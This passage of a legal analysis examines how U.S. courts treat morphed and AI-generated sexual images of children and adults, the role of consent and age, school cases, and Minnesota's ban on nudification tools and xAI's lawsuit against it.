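The same opinion bears on when the harm occurs. The trial judge had lengthened Mecham's sentence after finding the images sadistic. The Fifth Circuit reversed that increase because the enhancement requires pain when the image is made, and it treated the granddaughters' distress as coming later. That is hard to reconcile with the Sixth Circuit's statement that creation itself injures the child, although the Fifth Circuit was interpreting a sentencing rule, not the Constitution. A legislature that wants to punish creation should be ready to explain what the injury is before the child learns of the image.

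### New Hampshire's contrary ruling

Marshal Zidel, a photographer at a summer camp, put the faces of 15-year-old girls onto pictures of naked adults, according to the Associated Press (2008). He had not deliberately distributed them. The New Hampshire Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *State v. Zidel* (2008), holding that U.S. Supreme Court precedents required it to do so because punishing his mere possession of the images violated the First Amendment.

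The court ruled only on possession and left open whether the state could have punished Zidel for distributing the pictures. Press reports described the decision more broadly, as a ruling that the pictures were not child pornography. Justice Gary Hicks dissented, and Turley (2008) quotes his view that a child can be a victim without taking part in the sexual activity depicted.

*Zidel* conflicts with the federal decisions because the New Hampshire court said that it was following the federal Constitution, and Costa counted the case as a conflict. Other federal judges have tried to distinguish *Zidel* from the federal cases. Restani pointed out that Hotaling, unlike Zidel, had named the girls and prepared the pictures for a website. Sutton wrote that New Hampshire's law aimed only at harm from live sexual performances by children, while Congress also wanted to protect children's privacy and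 reputations.

### The Eighth Circuit, where Minnesota's case is

The Eighth Circuit's decisions matter most for xAI's lawsuit. The first, Judge Murphy's opinion in *United States v. Bach* (2005), concerned an image Bach received by email. Somebody had put the head of a well-known child entertainer onto a photograph of another boy, naked and in a sexual pose. The court upheld Bach's conviction because the picture recorded a crime against the boy whose body it showed and victimized the entertainer every time anyone displayed it.

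Murphy noted that this was not the typical morphing case, in which someone alters an innocent picture, and warned that applying the federal definition to other images might well violate the First Amendment. In a separate opinion, Judge Heaney thought Bach might have won if he had challenged the whole provision as overbroad instead of only its use against him.

The more typical case arrived nine years later. Jeffrey Anderson put the face of his 11-year-old half-sister onto a picture of two adults having sex and sent it to her on Facebook under a false name, with a caption saying that this was what they would do. He pleaded guilty to distributing child pornography but kept the right to appeal on First Amendment grounds. In Judge Colloton's opinion in *United States of America v. Jeffrey A. Anderson* (2014), the court upheld the conviction by a different route from the other circuits:

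1. It refused to treat the image as categorically unprotected. After *Stevens*, that category depends on the sexual abuse of a child in making the image, and Anderson had used a picture of adults.
2. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found a compelling interest in protecting the girl. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the feared harm depended on crimes that somebody might commit later, but a morphed image harms the identifiable child directly.
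3. It found no less restrictive way to protect her than forbidding Anderson to send the image.

Anderson had objected that the bodies were obviously adult and that he had sent the picture privately. Colloton answered that an image distributed online can do compelling harm to a child even if it is unrealistic and few people first see it. This reasoning helps a state that wants to ban labelled fakes, because in the Eighth Circuit an image of a child does not have to deceive anyone to be banned. Whether labelled fakes of adults do enough harm to justify a ban is an open question.

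Anderson, Hotaling and Mecham all lost, but the difference in the courts' reasoning matters for a new kind of law that restricts toolmakers. If an image is categorically unprotected, a state does not have to show that its ban is the least restrictive means. The Eighth Circuit does require that showing. It found that nothing less than a ban on sending the picture would work, but that finding was about Anderson, who sent it. Minnesota would have to show separately that it needs to restrict the toolmaker.

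Nudification also differs slightly from all of these cases because the software generates a body instead of taking one from a photograph. This probably makes no difference under *Anderson*, since nobody abuses a child to make either kind of picture.

Minnesota might try to avoid strict scrutiny by relying on the later case of Matthew Rouse, who had filmed himself having sex with a 16-year-old. The sex was legal in Nebraska, so Rouse argued that the videos recorded no crime. Colloton replied that the relevant crime was the unlawful production of the images. The state could argue that making a morphed image is also unlawful production. But Rouse's videos showed a real girl taking part, and the opinion relies on *Anderson* instead of questioning it. Also, if a legislature could remove protection from an image just by banning its production, the category would have no limits.

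The Minnesota Attorney General cites *Ferber* in telling the court that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no First Amendment protection. That claim is too broad, because *Free Speech Coalition* protects wholly synthetic images that are not obscene, and *Anderson* rejected the argument that morphed images are categorically unprotected. The overstatement may not hurt the state's case much, because its ban covers only images of identifiable people, and under *Anderson* a state can still punish the distribution of explicit images of identifiable minors. A judge could reasonably count those images among the law's valid applications, but not on the ground that *Ferber* decided the question.

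### Obscene generated images at home

None of the morphed-image cases decided whether *Stanley*'s protection for the home applies. The leading case on AI images and the home concerns images that depict no real child. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer who had allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual pictures of young children. The Independent reports that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images.

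Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending them to a minor. In 2025 District Judge James Peterson dismissed only the possession charge, and on August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit affirmed. The government had conceded that the images showed no actual child and that the possession charge rested solely on what Anderegg kept at home.

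The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had moved in interstate commerce. The court answered that Stanley's film reels almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults, but the court found that the decision depended on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

That left the question of whether protecting children justified an exception, as it had in *Osborne*. The government again argued that the images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, support the market for real images and make prosecutions harder. The judges said the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*. They had misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, but only the Supreme Court can overrule it.

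Better evidence could produce a different result from *Anderegg*. *Free Speech Coalition* leaves open the possibility of "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse, and the government in *Anderegg* merely repeated its earlier arguments. The court looked at some of the research itself and found it inconclusive. Prosecutors can also still charge people who make or share obscene images, as they did in this case. A ruling against the production charge would be a much larger change than this decision.

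The decision also does not protect people who nudify real children. Costa said in a footnote that Mecham had not raised a privacy defence based on *Stanley*, so the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether one exists for morphed images. The state would have a good reply to such a defence, because *Osborne* allowed an exception to protect identifiable victims, and a morphed image has an identifiable victim. A defendant would argue that a picture nobody else sees does the child little harm. The Eighth Circuit has not resolved this either, since Anderson had sent his image and Bach's image recorded real abuse.

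### Models trained on abuse images

Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* wrote separately about an argument the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. The judges wrote that if demand for synthetic images creates demand for real ones as training material, many of the concerns in *Osborne* would return. They did not decide the question because the record contained too little evidence.

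The argument challenges the central assumption of *Free Speech Coalition*, that people can make synthetic images without harming a child. It is most persuasive when someone deliberately trains a model on abuse images to produce more of them. The maker is then using real images to create synthetic ones, and has a reason to look for more real ones.

The argument that a model's output is unprotected because its training data included child abuse images is weaker for a general-purpose model whose developer accidentally collected a few hundred of them among a vast number of other images. Those few hundred may have had no detectable effect on a given picture, and the picture does not show the children in them. If any contamination made a model's output unprotected, the rule would also be hard to confine to sexual images, since the same training set shaped the landscapes the model produces. A state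 can address the problem more directly by punishing people who knowingly collect or keep abuse images for training, as *Ferber* and *Osborne* already allow.

### Legal status by type of image

| Image | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Real child in sexually explicit conduct | Unprotected (*Ferber*) | Punishable (*Osborne*) |
| Real child's face on the body of another real child in a sexual pose | Unprotected (*Bach*, on receiving such an image) | Probably punishable, because the image records abuse |
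| Real child's face on an adult's body, or probably on a generated one, in sexually explicit conduct | Unprotected in the Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits; in the Eighth, a ban must satisfy strict scrutiny, and the ban on sharing did (*Anderson*) | Convictions upheld in the Second and Fifth Circuits, but a *Stanley* defence remains open in the Fifth; protected in New Hampshire; undecided in the Eighth |
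| Real child, nude or topless but not lascivious | Outside the federal definition of child pornography; the TAKE IT DOWN Act may apply to publishing; a broader state ban would probably face strict scrutiny | No federal child pornography offence |
| No real child, obscene | Punishable under section 1466A | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) |
| No real child, not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected |
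| No real child, from a model trained on abuse images | Undecided; for now the answer depends on whether the image is obscene | Undecided |

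## Consent, and why it cannot settle cases involving minors

State courts have upheld five laws against sharing real intimate images, and all five apply only when the person shown did not consent. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools has no such limit, and its critics mostly want the state to add one. They have a good case when the pictures are of adults, although a toolmaker cannot reliably find out whether the person in a photograph agreed. Consent is the wrong test for pictures of children because a child's agreement has no legal effect.

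### What an adult agrees to

An adult can agree to one use of a picture and refuse another. A woman who lets a friend photograph her at a party has not agreed to a nude version of the photograph. If she later asks him to make one for her alone, she still has not agreed to let anyone post it on a website. Under a law that requires only "consent," without specifying to what, the friend can cite her permission for one use to defend another.

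The U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation and coercion. Posting a holiday photograph in public does not meet that definition. A catalogue model's signature on a form that lets a shop "edit" her pictures probably does not meet it either, since she would not have had nudity in mind. Under the Act, showing an image to one person does not authorize that person to publish it, so a woman who makes a nude of herself with AI and sends it to her boyfriend can still object if he posts it.

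The definition does not settle whether people can withdraw consent. A performer might license AI-made nudes of herself and leave the business a year later. It would be unfair to convict someone for publishing an image while the permission was still valid, but having to remove it later is a much smaller burden on the publisher. The Act's removal process does not reflect this difference. It covers images "published without the consent" of the person shown, so a platform could refuse the performer's request because she had consented at the time of publication.

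People who sell sexual images may get less protection, because the federal crime excludes what an adult has already exposed publicly or commercially. Miers warns that a court could apply this exclusion to anyone who has ever shared intimate content in that way. A drafter can prevent this by stating that consent to one image is not consent to any other.

### Why a tool cannot check

When a request arrives, the toolmaker has a photograph, an instruction and perhaps an email address. None of these shows who is in the photograph or whether that person consents. A dishonest user can tick a box that says "I have this person's permission", and many dedicated nudification sites don't even include one.

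When users want pictures of themselves, a toolmaker could check that the photograph shows them by comparing it with a live video of their face. Indicator reports that Meta already has a similar service, which matches a video selfie to the user's profile pictures. The check would stop most people from uploading a classmate's photograph. But users would have to give a company biometric data along with their nude pictures, and a violent partner could force someone to sit in front of the camera.

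Consent is harder to establish when the person pictured is not the user. The toolmaker would have to reach that person, confirm their identity and describe the image before making it. Even then, it would know only that the right person had clicked "yes". It could not tell whether someone, such as a husband, had coerced them, and coerced consent does not count under the federal definition. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can skip these steps.

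A law with an exception for consent must specify who is liable for mistakes about consent. A toolmaker that is liable whenever consent is missing will probably refuse almost every request, including honest ones, while one that is liable only when it knew has a reason not to ask. A sensible middle course is a defence for toolmakers that matched a live face to the photograph and recorded that person's agreement to the specific image. This would not catch every coerced agreement, but in the ordinary case, where a man uses a stranger's Instagram photograph, it would make it very hard for him to pass the image off as consensual.

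### Minnesota's decision to leave consent out

The Minnesota Legislature's ban, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, is described in its text as "prohibiting access to nudification technology" and never mentions consent. A sponsor of the bill said that the omission was intentional and that consensual and nonconsensual images cannot be told apart. Erin Maye Quade, the bill's state senate sponsor, argued in RAINN's *Minnesota legislature passes bill to ban nudification apps* that the only way to protect people is to make companies stop allowing this use of their products.

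A consensual fake and an abusive one may be identical, pixel for pixel, so no filter can sort them. The claim that they cannot be told apart is much less convincing when applied to courts, because prosecutors in a revenge porn case ask the person in the photograph about consent rather than looking for signs of it in the image. Minnesota's 2023 laws on sharing deepfakes require proof that consent was missing, and nobody seems to think this makes them unworkable.

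The better argument for the omission is that it helps prevent abuse. A victim can testify only if she finds out about the image, and many never do. If the law let a toolmaker produce any image that a user described as consensual, most of the abuse would continue until somebody discovered it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, told Indicator that Minnesota could plausibly argue that it needed a ban this general to prevent misuse. But he also thought the breadth of the definitions, which cover services that could generate consensual nudes, raised real questions about less restrictive alternatives. Later the same day, he wrote that xAI's arguments looked strong.

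Riana Pfefferkorn's examples of lawful use were transgender people picturing a transition and sex workers sharing nudes of themselves. She agrees that almost all deepfake pornography is nonconsensual, and for that reason thinks the legislature should have limited the law to nonconsensual images. She also called the law a de facto ban on pornography, but that description goes too far, because the law does not apply to a film of consenting performers or to a generated picture of nobody in particular.

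The state replies that the ban deprives consenting adults of nothing they need. The Minnesota Attorney General writes that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one, and that an adult who wants one of a partner can ask. The Attorney General compares this with a federal case about copy protection on DVDs, in which a teacher supposedly needed illegal software to show clips in class. The court answered that the teacher could use a DVD player and fast-forward.

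The comparison works for some users but not for Pfefferkorn's transgender example. The teacher's pupils would see the same clip either way, but a person cannot photograph a body they do not yet have. A woman deciding about breast reconstruction after cancer is in a similar position. Other adults may want a fabricated nude because a leak would not expose their real bodies. The state also points out that its ban allows images made with substantial human skill, for instance in Photoshop. That helps people who have the skill or can pay for it, but someone who has told nobody about wanting to transition is unlikely to hire an artist.

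The brief's account of the harm has the same gap. Minnesota argues that the injury happens when the software makes the image, because the software immediately shows it to the user who asked. If the user is the person in the picture, nobody has seen anything she did not choose to show. The state says that the vast majority of nudified images are not consensual. That is very likely true, but it shows only that the ban is usually justified, not why it should apply when consent is clear.

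An exception for adults who verify that the picture is of themselves would answer most of these objections with little harm to victims. Exempting any image that a user describes as consensual would give abusers an easy excuse. It is harder to decide whether to allow verified consent from a third person, such as a performer who hires a studio. A legislature could reasonably leave out third-person consent at first, because there is little evidence of demand for it and one person can easily pressure another to agree.

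Another way to avoid the problem is to limit the law to children, which removes the need for a consent exception. When Minnesota was considering an earlier version of its bill in March 2025, Insurance Journal's *Minnesota Bill Aims to Combat Sexually Explicit, AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2025) reported Pfefferkorn's view that covering only images of real children might help it survive a First Amendment challenge. But such a law would have done nothing for the more than 80 women whose pictures led to the bill.

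### Why a child's agreement does not count

American law does not let children consent to sexual images of themselves, and parents cannot consent for them. In Minnesota, a person who was used in a sexual performance as a minor can sue for damages. Consent by the minor or a parent is not a defence, nor is a mistake about the minor's age (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2023). South Dakota has the same rule for a group of criminal charges (South Dakota Legislature, *Consent or mistake of age not a defense*, 2024).

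The rule is this strict for several reasons. A 14-year-old may not foresee that a picture could still be circulating when she is 30. Adults and older teenagers can easily pressure her into saying yes. If her agreement mattered, defence lawyers would also question her about it in court, shifting the trial's focus from the defendant's conduct to hers. Requiring a parent's permission would not solve these problems, since the parent is sometimes the abuser or the person selling the images.

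These statutes do not clearly cover nudification. Minnesota's *Use of Minors in Sexual Performance Prohibited* defines a sexual performance as one that "uses a minor to depict actual or simulated sexual conduct". A girl has not performed anything when someone runs her yearbook portrait through an undressing program. A court might stretch the definition to cover her, but a legislature should not rely on that, and should state in the nudification law itself that the consent of a minor, or of a minor's parent, is no defence.

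"Nonconsensual" is a poor word to use in a law that covers children because it implies that a consensual version exists and is legal. A prosecutor would have to prove that a 13-year-old did not agree, even though the child's agreement should not affect whether an adult is guilty. But a boy who made a picture that his girlfriend asked for deserves different treatment from one who made it to torment her, and a judge or prosecutor can take that into account when deciding what should happen to him.

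### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act treats minors

Congress left consent out of the part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act that makes it a crime to publish digital forgeries of minors. The prosecutor has to prove the publisher's purpose instead of a lack of consent.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Forgery of an adult | Forgery of a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing consent | Yes | No |
| The person had not exposed the same thing publicly or commercially | Yes | No |
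| Not a matter of public concern | Yes | No |
| Harm or purpose | Publication caused harm, or the publisher meant it to | The publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
| Maximum prison term for publishing | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum prison term for threatening to publish | 18 months | 30 months |

Purpose is a sensible substitute for consent in most cases. A purpose test excludes a doctor who uses an image in teaching and a parent who sends one to the police, both of whom the Act also expressly exempts. It covers the typical school case, where boys pass a picture around to humiliate a girl, without anyone having to ask her whether she agreed.

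But in one respect the rule protects children less than adults. Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime if it causes harm, even if the publisher meant none, whereas publishing one of a minor is a crime only if the publisher had a purpose such as humiliation or sexual gratification. Suppose a 16-year-old forwards a fake nude of a classmate to a group chat with the message "has everyone seen this?" If a jury believes he was gossiping, with no wish to humiliate her and no sexual interest in the picture, he has not committed this crime, although he might have if she had been 18. Congress could close the gap by also making it a crime to publish a forgery of a minor while reckless about causing serious harm.

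The provision is mainly useful against nude and topless pictures, since it excludes images that meet the federal definition of child pornography, which already carry heavier penalties.

The removal duty still depends on consent, for minors as well as adults, and the Act's definition of consent does not mention age. A removal request must state that the image was published without consent. A 15-year-old who posts a fabricated nude of herself and regrets it the next day would have trouble stating that. The obvious fix is to add a sentence saying that no minor can consent for the purposes of removal.

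### Four hard cases

Suppose a 16-year-old uploads her own photograph, gets back a fabricated nude and shows it to nobody. She has wronged no one, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act would not penalize her even if she posted the image, because it exempts people who publish forgeries of themselves. The federal child pornography law has no such exemption, so if the image shows sexually explicit conduct, she is both the victim and the offender. Courts have accepted that result for real images. In *In re S.K.* (2019), Maryland's highest court upheld a finding that a 16-year-old girl had distributed child pornography by texting two friends a video of herself.

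Prosecuting minors over images of themselves, real or fabricated, is a bad way to protect them from exploitation. A drafter should exempt them, but the exemption should not cover the toolmaker. Like a bar that serves a child, a company that sells a sexual image to a 16-year-old cannot excuse itself by saying that she requested it.

A 17-year-old boy might use AI to make a nude image of his 17-year-old girlfriend at her request. *Minnesota Statutory Rape Laws*, a legal guide, puts the state's age of consent at 16, so the two can lawfully have sex. For sexual performances, however, the law treats everyone under 18 as a minor. The two ages can be partly reconciled because a picture can outlast the relationship and reach people neither teenager chose. A Florida appeals court relied on that risk in *A.H. v. State* (2007), when it upheld a juvenile finding against a 16-year-old girl who had emailed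 intimate photographs to her 17-year-old boyfriend.

The federal purpose test has a strange result here. If the boy sends her the finished picture, he plainly means to arouse her sexual desire or his own, which meets the test. Whether he has committed a federal crime would then depend on whether a private message counts as publishing, which the Congressional Research Service considers an open question. She is exempt because the picture shows her, but he is not. Many states have close-in-age exceptions to their laws on sex between teenagers, and a similar exception would work for images. It should apply only if both teenagers agreed and nobody passed the picture on. This is the only situation in which a minor's agreement should have legal effect, and that effect should be limited to whether the other teenager faces prosecution.

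A 30-year-old nudifies a photograph of herself at 15. She can consent now, but she was too young to consent when the photograph was taken. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would probably treat her as an adult, because its test is whether the person shown "is" a minor. The child pornography definition treats her as a minor, because it includes people who were minors in the original picture. Most of the usual reasons for punishment are missing, since the only identifiable person has agreed to the image and no one abused her to make it, so a prosecutor would be wise not to charge her.

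A toolmaker should refuse an adult who asks it to nudify a childhood photo of herself, even though she consents. It cannot distinguish her from a stranger who found the photo, and even a perfect face match would show only that the child pictured grew up to be the user. The result would also be a realistic sexual image of a child, which other people could misuse if it leaked. Refusing does her very little harm, and the law should not penalise a company for refusing.

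In the last and most common case, a user uploads a picture of a young woman and states that she is 18. This statement is no more reliable than the one about consent, so the toolmaker may try to estimate her age from the photograph. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a U.S. government laboratory, published tests of six programs that do this. On visa photographs, the lowest average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for female faces, which matters because most victims are women and girls.

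An average error of three years is large when the legal cutoff is a single birthday. As a rough illustration, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with that average and are as likely to be too high as too low. A program would then classify about 30 percent of 16-year-olds as 18 or older. A toolmaker could require that people look at least 25, which would cut that share to about 1 percent, but the program would then reject nearly four in five 22-year-olds. Real errors differ by age and by program, so these figures show only the rough size of the trade-off. Party snapshots with filters and make-up would probably give worse results than visa photographs.

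Age estimation also cannot show whether an adult whose photograph passes the test agreed to be undressed. A toolmaker can avoid both the age and consent problems by refusing to undress any real person, or by allowing it only for users who have proved their age and identity.

The law must also decide how to treat someone who made an honest mistake about age. A rule that such a mistake is no defence is easy to apply to a photographer, who can meet the child and ask for identification, but it is harsher for a company that handles millions of photographs of strangers. The Supreme Court has been uneasy about such rules where speech is involved. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), it read the federal child pornography law to require that a distributor know the performer was a minor. Criminal statutes should require at least recklessness about age. For civil penalties against a toolmaker,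 the law could presume fault unless the company shows that it took reasonable precautions, and accepting a user's bare statement about age should never count as one.

### When the maker is also a minor

Laws against child sexual abuse material were written with adult offenders in mind, and adults do use AI nudification tools against children. The hearing record that the Minnesota Attorney General cites includes the case of a Minnesota school district employee who photographed children in his care and used AI to make sexual abuse images of them. Federal prosecutors charged him, and treating his conduct as a serious crime is uncontroversial.

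In schools, however, the maker is often about as old as the victim. By April 2026, Indicator had tracked 23 cases of deepfake abuse in American school communities since 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The count covers only cases that became public. The Minnesota record describes boys who passed pictures around in the lunchroom, on the school bus and in group chats. Molly Kelly told legislators that a 12-year-old could make such a picture in the time it takes to walk between classes.

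In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, two boys at a private school made sexual images of about 60 girls. Prosecutors charged them in December 2024 with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, along with other offences. About a year earlier, the school had received a tip but had not told the police. The district attorney concluded that state law had not required it to. After parents threatened to sue, the head of the school and the president of its board left.

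In Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, fabricated nudes of middle-school girls spread in August 2025. The Associated Press reported that a 13-year-old victim asked her school for help and staff doubted the pictures existed. On the bus that afternoon, she hit a boy she accused of showing one around. The school district expelled her for more than ten weeks. The sheriff's office later charged two boys under a state law on AI-made images and decided not to charge her.

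The school district in Beverly Hills, California, handled one case mainly through discipline. Middle school students had put the faces of 16 classmates on AI-made nude bodies. In March 2024, within weeks of learning about the pictures, the school board voted to expel five eighth-graders.

In these three cases, similar conduct by children of similar ages led to dozens of serious charges in one place, charges under a narrower law in another and expulsion in a third. How quickly adults responded depended largely on whether they believed the girls. Three cases cannot show which response works best, and because juvenile courts often close their proceedings, the charges are easier to find than the results.

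### Charges, lesser offences and school discipline

| Response | What it can do | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Child pornography charge | Reach making and keeping an image as well as sharing it; give police strong powers to seize devices | Severe penalties, in some states including sex-offender registration; may not cover topless or plain nude pictures |
| Lesser offence for fabricated intimate images | Cover all nude pictures; give a juvenile court room to order counselling or community service | Many such laws apply only after someone shares the image |
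| School discipline | Separate the students within days; needs no proof beyond reasonable doubt | Cannot recover copies; varies from school to school; reaches only enrolled students |

The lesser offence suits most first cases between classmates. A 13-year-old who makes one picture has done serious harm, and the girl in it is entitled to see adults treat it as serious. But a conviction under a law designed for people who trade in recordings of abuse can follow him for decades, and a prosecutor who finds that excessive may bring no charge. A legislature can reserve the heavier charge for extortion, for large numbers of victims and for children who continue after a warning. It should also protect victims and school staff who keep a copy as evidence, because possession laws can otherwise apply to them.

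Federal law will seldom decide these cases, since federal prosecutors generally leave juveniles to the states. State legislators therefore need to consider young offenders when they set penalties. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu of Stanford interviewed 52 people, including educators, police, legislators and victims, for a 2025 study of AI-generated abuse material. They found that lawmakers had often not considered that the offender might be another child.

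The First Amendment also limits how public schools can discipline students. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a student whose school had punished her for a vulgar off-campus post, and said that schools have less power over what students say off campus. The Court also said schools may still need to regulate some off-campus speech, including severe bullying or harassment of particular individuals. A fake nude of a classmate fits that description even if a boy makes it at home, especially once other students have seen it. A school has a weaker case against a boy who never showed the picture to anyone, though it can still keep him away from the girl if she finds out.

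The larger problem is that few schools have prepared for this. Grossman and her colleagues found that most were not discussing nudification tools with students, and that some had mishandled incidents. A 2024 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology found that schools concentrated on punishing the student responsible and offered victims little help. A girl who has to sit in class with people who have seen the picture needs help getting it removed, and needs the boy responsible moved to another room, before the school decides on a punishment.

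A law can require schools to report such images to the police and the victim's parents within a day, and to name a staff member to help with removal requests. It can also forbid schools from disciplining a victim for possessing an image of herself. None of these duties restricts anyone's speech. They would still be needed if a court upheld a ban on the tools, because students could keep using foreign sites and models they had already downloaded.

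## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's ban applies to companies that offer nudification tools and to anyone who advertises them, but not to users who make pictures with them. As of October 2026, no court had ruled on whether the ban is constitutional. The rulings in xAI's lawsuit concern only whether the company needs protection from the law while the case goes on, and the October ruling that suspended enforcement contained no reasons. The text of the statute is therefore the best guide to how the law would apply if it came back into force.

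### What counts as nudifying

House File 1606 is now section 325E.91 of the Minnesota Statutes. In the version that the Minnesota Legislature enacted, software "nudifies" a picture or video if the result meets both of these conditions:

1. It depicts an intimate part that "an original unaltered image or video" of an identifiable individual did not depict.
2. It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual.

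The first condition assumes that there is an original, as there plainly is when a user uploads a photograph. If a user instead types an actress's name and asks for a nude, the state would have to argue that any existing photograph of her counts as the original. The definition covers images that software has "altered or generated", which suggests that legislators meant to include this case, but they could have settled the question by stating that no upload is necessary.

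People are identifiable if they or anyone else can recognise them from the image, or if personal information appears with it. A distinctive tattoo or a name in a caption could be enough. The definition is the same for adults and children.

The most disputed term is "intimate part". The legislature took its definition from section 609.341, part of the state's sexual assault laws. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, that section covers the inner thigh, groin and buttocks as well as the genital area and the "breast of a human being". The list makes sense in a law about touching, because an unwanted hand on someone's inner thigh is an assault even if the victim is fully dressed, but it makes less sense in a law about pictures, because inner thighs are visible at any swimming pool. The word "breast" is also not limited to women, so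 xAI argues that the ban covers pictures of shirtless men.

The Minnesota Attorney General accepts part of this reading and agrees that the law covers using software to show a clothed person in a Speedo. The state also argues in its brief that if Minnesota law gives no clear guidance on the term, the federal court should ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what it means.

The bill originally had a narrower definition. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Minnesota House Bill HF1606 Latest Draft* (2025) used the one in section 604.32, the state's civil law on sharing deepfakes, which covers the genitals, pubic area, anus and a woman's exposed nipple. A shirtless man would have fallen outside it, and so would most swimwear pictures. An amendment from the commerce committee of the Minnesota House of Representatives replaced it with the broader list. Other changes made the bill narrower:

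| Feature | First draft, February 2025 | Enacted law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | Genitals, pubic area, anus, female nipple | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, breast |
| The two conditions | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
| Penalty | At least $500,000 per violation | At most $500,000 per violation |
| Tools that require skill | Covered | Exempt |
| Advertising | Not mentioned | Banned |

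The change from "either" to "both" was important because the first draft's definition would have covered software that undressed a cartoon character. The first condition did not yet require a real person.

### What the law forbids

Minnesota's ban prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from allowing a user to access, download or use it to nudify a picture, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. The text contains no exception for consent and no mental-state requirement.

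xAI calls this strict liability. The word "allow" leaves a little room for argument, because a company that blocks nudification but misses one disguised request has not allowed it in the ordinary sense of the word. A court trying to save the law could adopt that reading. The objection is that the legislature could have written "knowingly allow" and did not.

The advertising ban applies to everyone, including people who don't own a nudification tool. It covers advertisements for any service that nudifies pictures, even if the advertisement is about something else. If users can get a general image editor to undress people, an advertisement for its colouring pages arguably breaks the law. A ban on promoting a service as a way to nudify pictures would have avoided this problem.

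A service is exempt if it "requires the technical skill of a user" to nudify a picture. Technical skill means the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human creator. The exemption therefore depends on how hard the tool is to use. An image editor that could produce a nude from one sentence is not exempt, even if an artist spends a day using it to refine a satirical picture. If an expert humiliates someone with a program that requires such skill, the program's maker is still exempt.

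Editing software with generative features and open-weight models are both hard to classify. The state gives Photoshop as an example of an exempt tool, but Photoshop now includes generative editing, so some of its features may be exempt while others are not. An open-weight model may take expertise to install but almost no skill to use afterward. Its developer would probably not qualify for the exemption, because the definition concerns skill in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output".

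The law also leaves Section 230's protections in place, and it is unsettled whether they cover a picture that a company's own model generated.

### What a violation could cost

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". The penalty is for each use of the tool, however many people later see the picture. Gizmodo wrongly describes it as a fine every time someone accesses a deepfake, which would make a single viral picture ruinous.

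It is less clear whether a user who makes ten pictures in one sitting has used the tool once or ten times. The difference is large:

| What happens | Maximum if each image is a use | Maximum if each sitting is a use |
|---|---|---|
| One user makes 1 image | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| One user makes 10 images in one sitting | $5 million | $500,000 |
| 100 users each make 10 images in one sitting | $500 million | $50 million |

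A large company could face heavy penalties even with a good filter. Suppose users send an image editor a million nudification requests in a year and its filter blocks 99.9 percent of them. The maximum penalty for the 1,000 images that get through is $500 million if each one counts as a violation. For comparison, SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside just over half a billion dollars for possible losses in litigation over Grok and other claims, according to the state's brief.

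These amounts are maximums, and a judge could impose far less on a company that had tried hard to prevent abuse. But the section lists no factors for choosing an amount, so a company cannot predict how much its precautions would reduce the penalty. Against advertisers, the attorney general may have to rely on the smaller penalties in section 8.31, a general statute on unlawful business practices, because an advertisement is not an access, a download or a use.

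The person shown in a picture can also sue the toolmaker. A court may award up to three times the victim's actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. A victim who proved losses of $20,000 could receive up to $60,000 before any punitive damages. The law sets no minimum award. The victim also has to find out which tool was used, which may be impossible if the person who made the picture won't say.

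Penalties the state collects fund services for crime victims. A later act changed the details of that funding, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary by the Minnesota House's research staff.

### From near-unanimous vote to lawsuit

The House passed the bill 132 to 1 on April 23, 2026, and the Senate passed it 65 to 0 on April 29. *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives the votes. Governor Tim Walz signed the bill on May 7, and the law was due to take effect on August 1.

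xAI sued Keith Ellison, the attorney general, on July 27. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against xAI. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. In a two-page ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he wrote that waiting nearly three months after the governor signed the law "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had told the two sides to look for a temporary agreement, but they could not reach one, so he set a hearing for August 19 and the law took effect.

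xAI then needed a preliminary injunction, which would last until the end of the lawsuit. A judge deciding whether to grant one considers:

- whether the challenger is likely to win
- whether the challenger will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not repair
- whether that harm outweighs the harm an injunction would do to others
- whether an injunction is in the public interest

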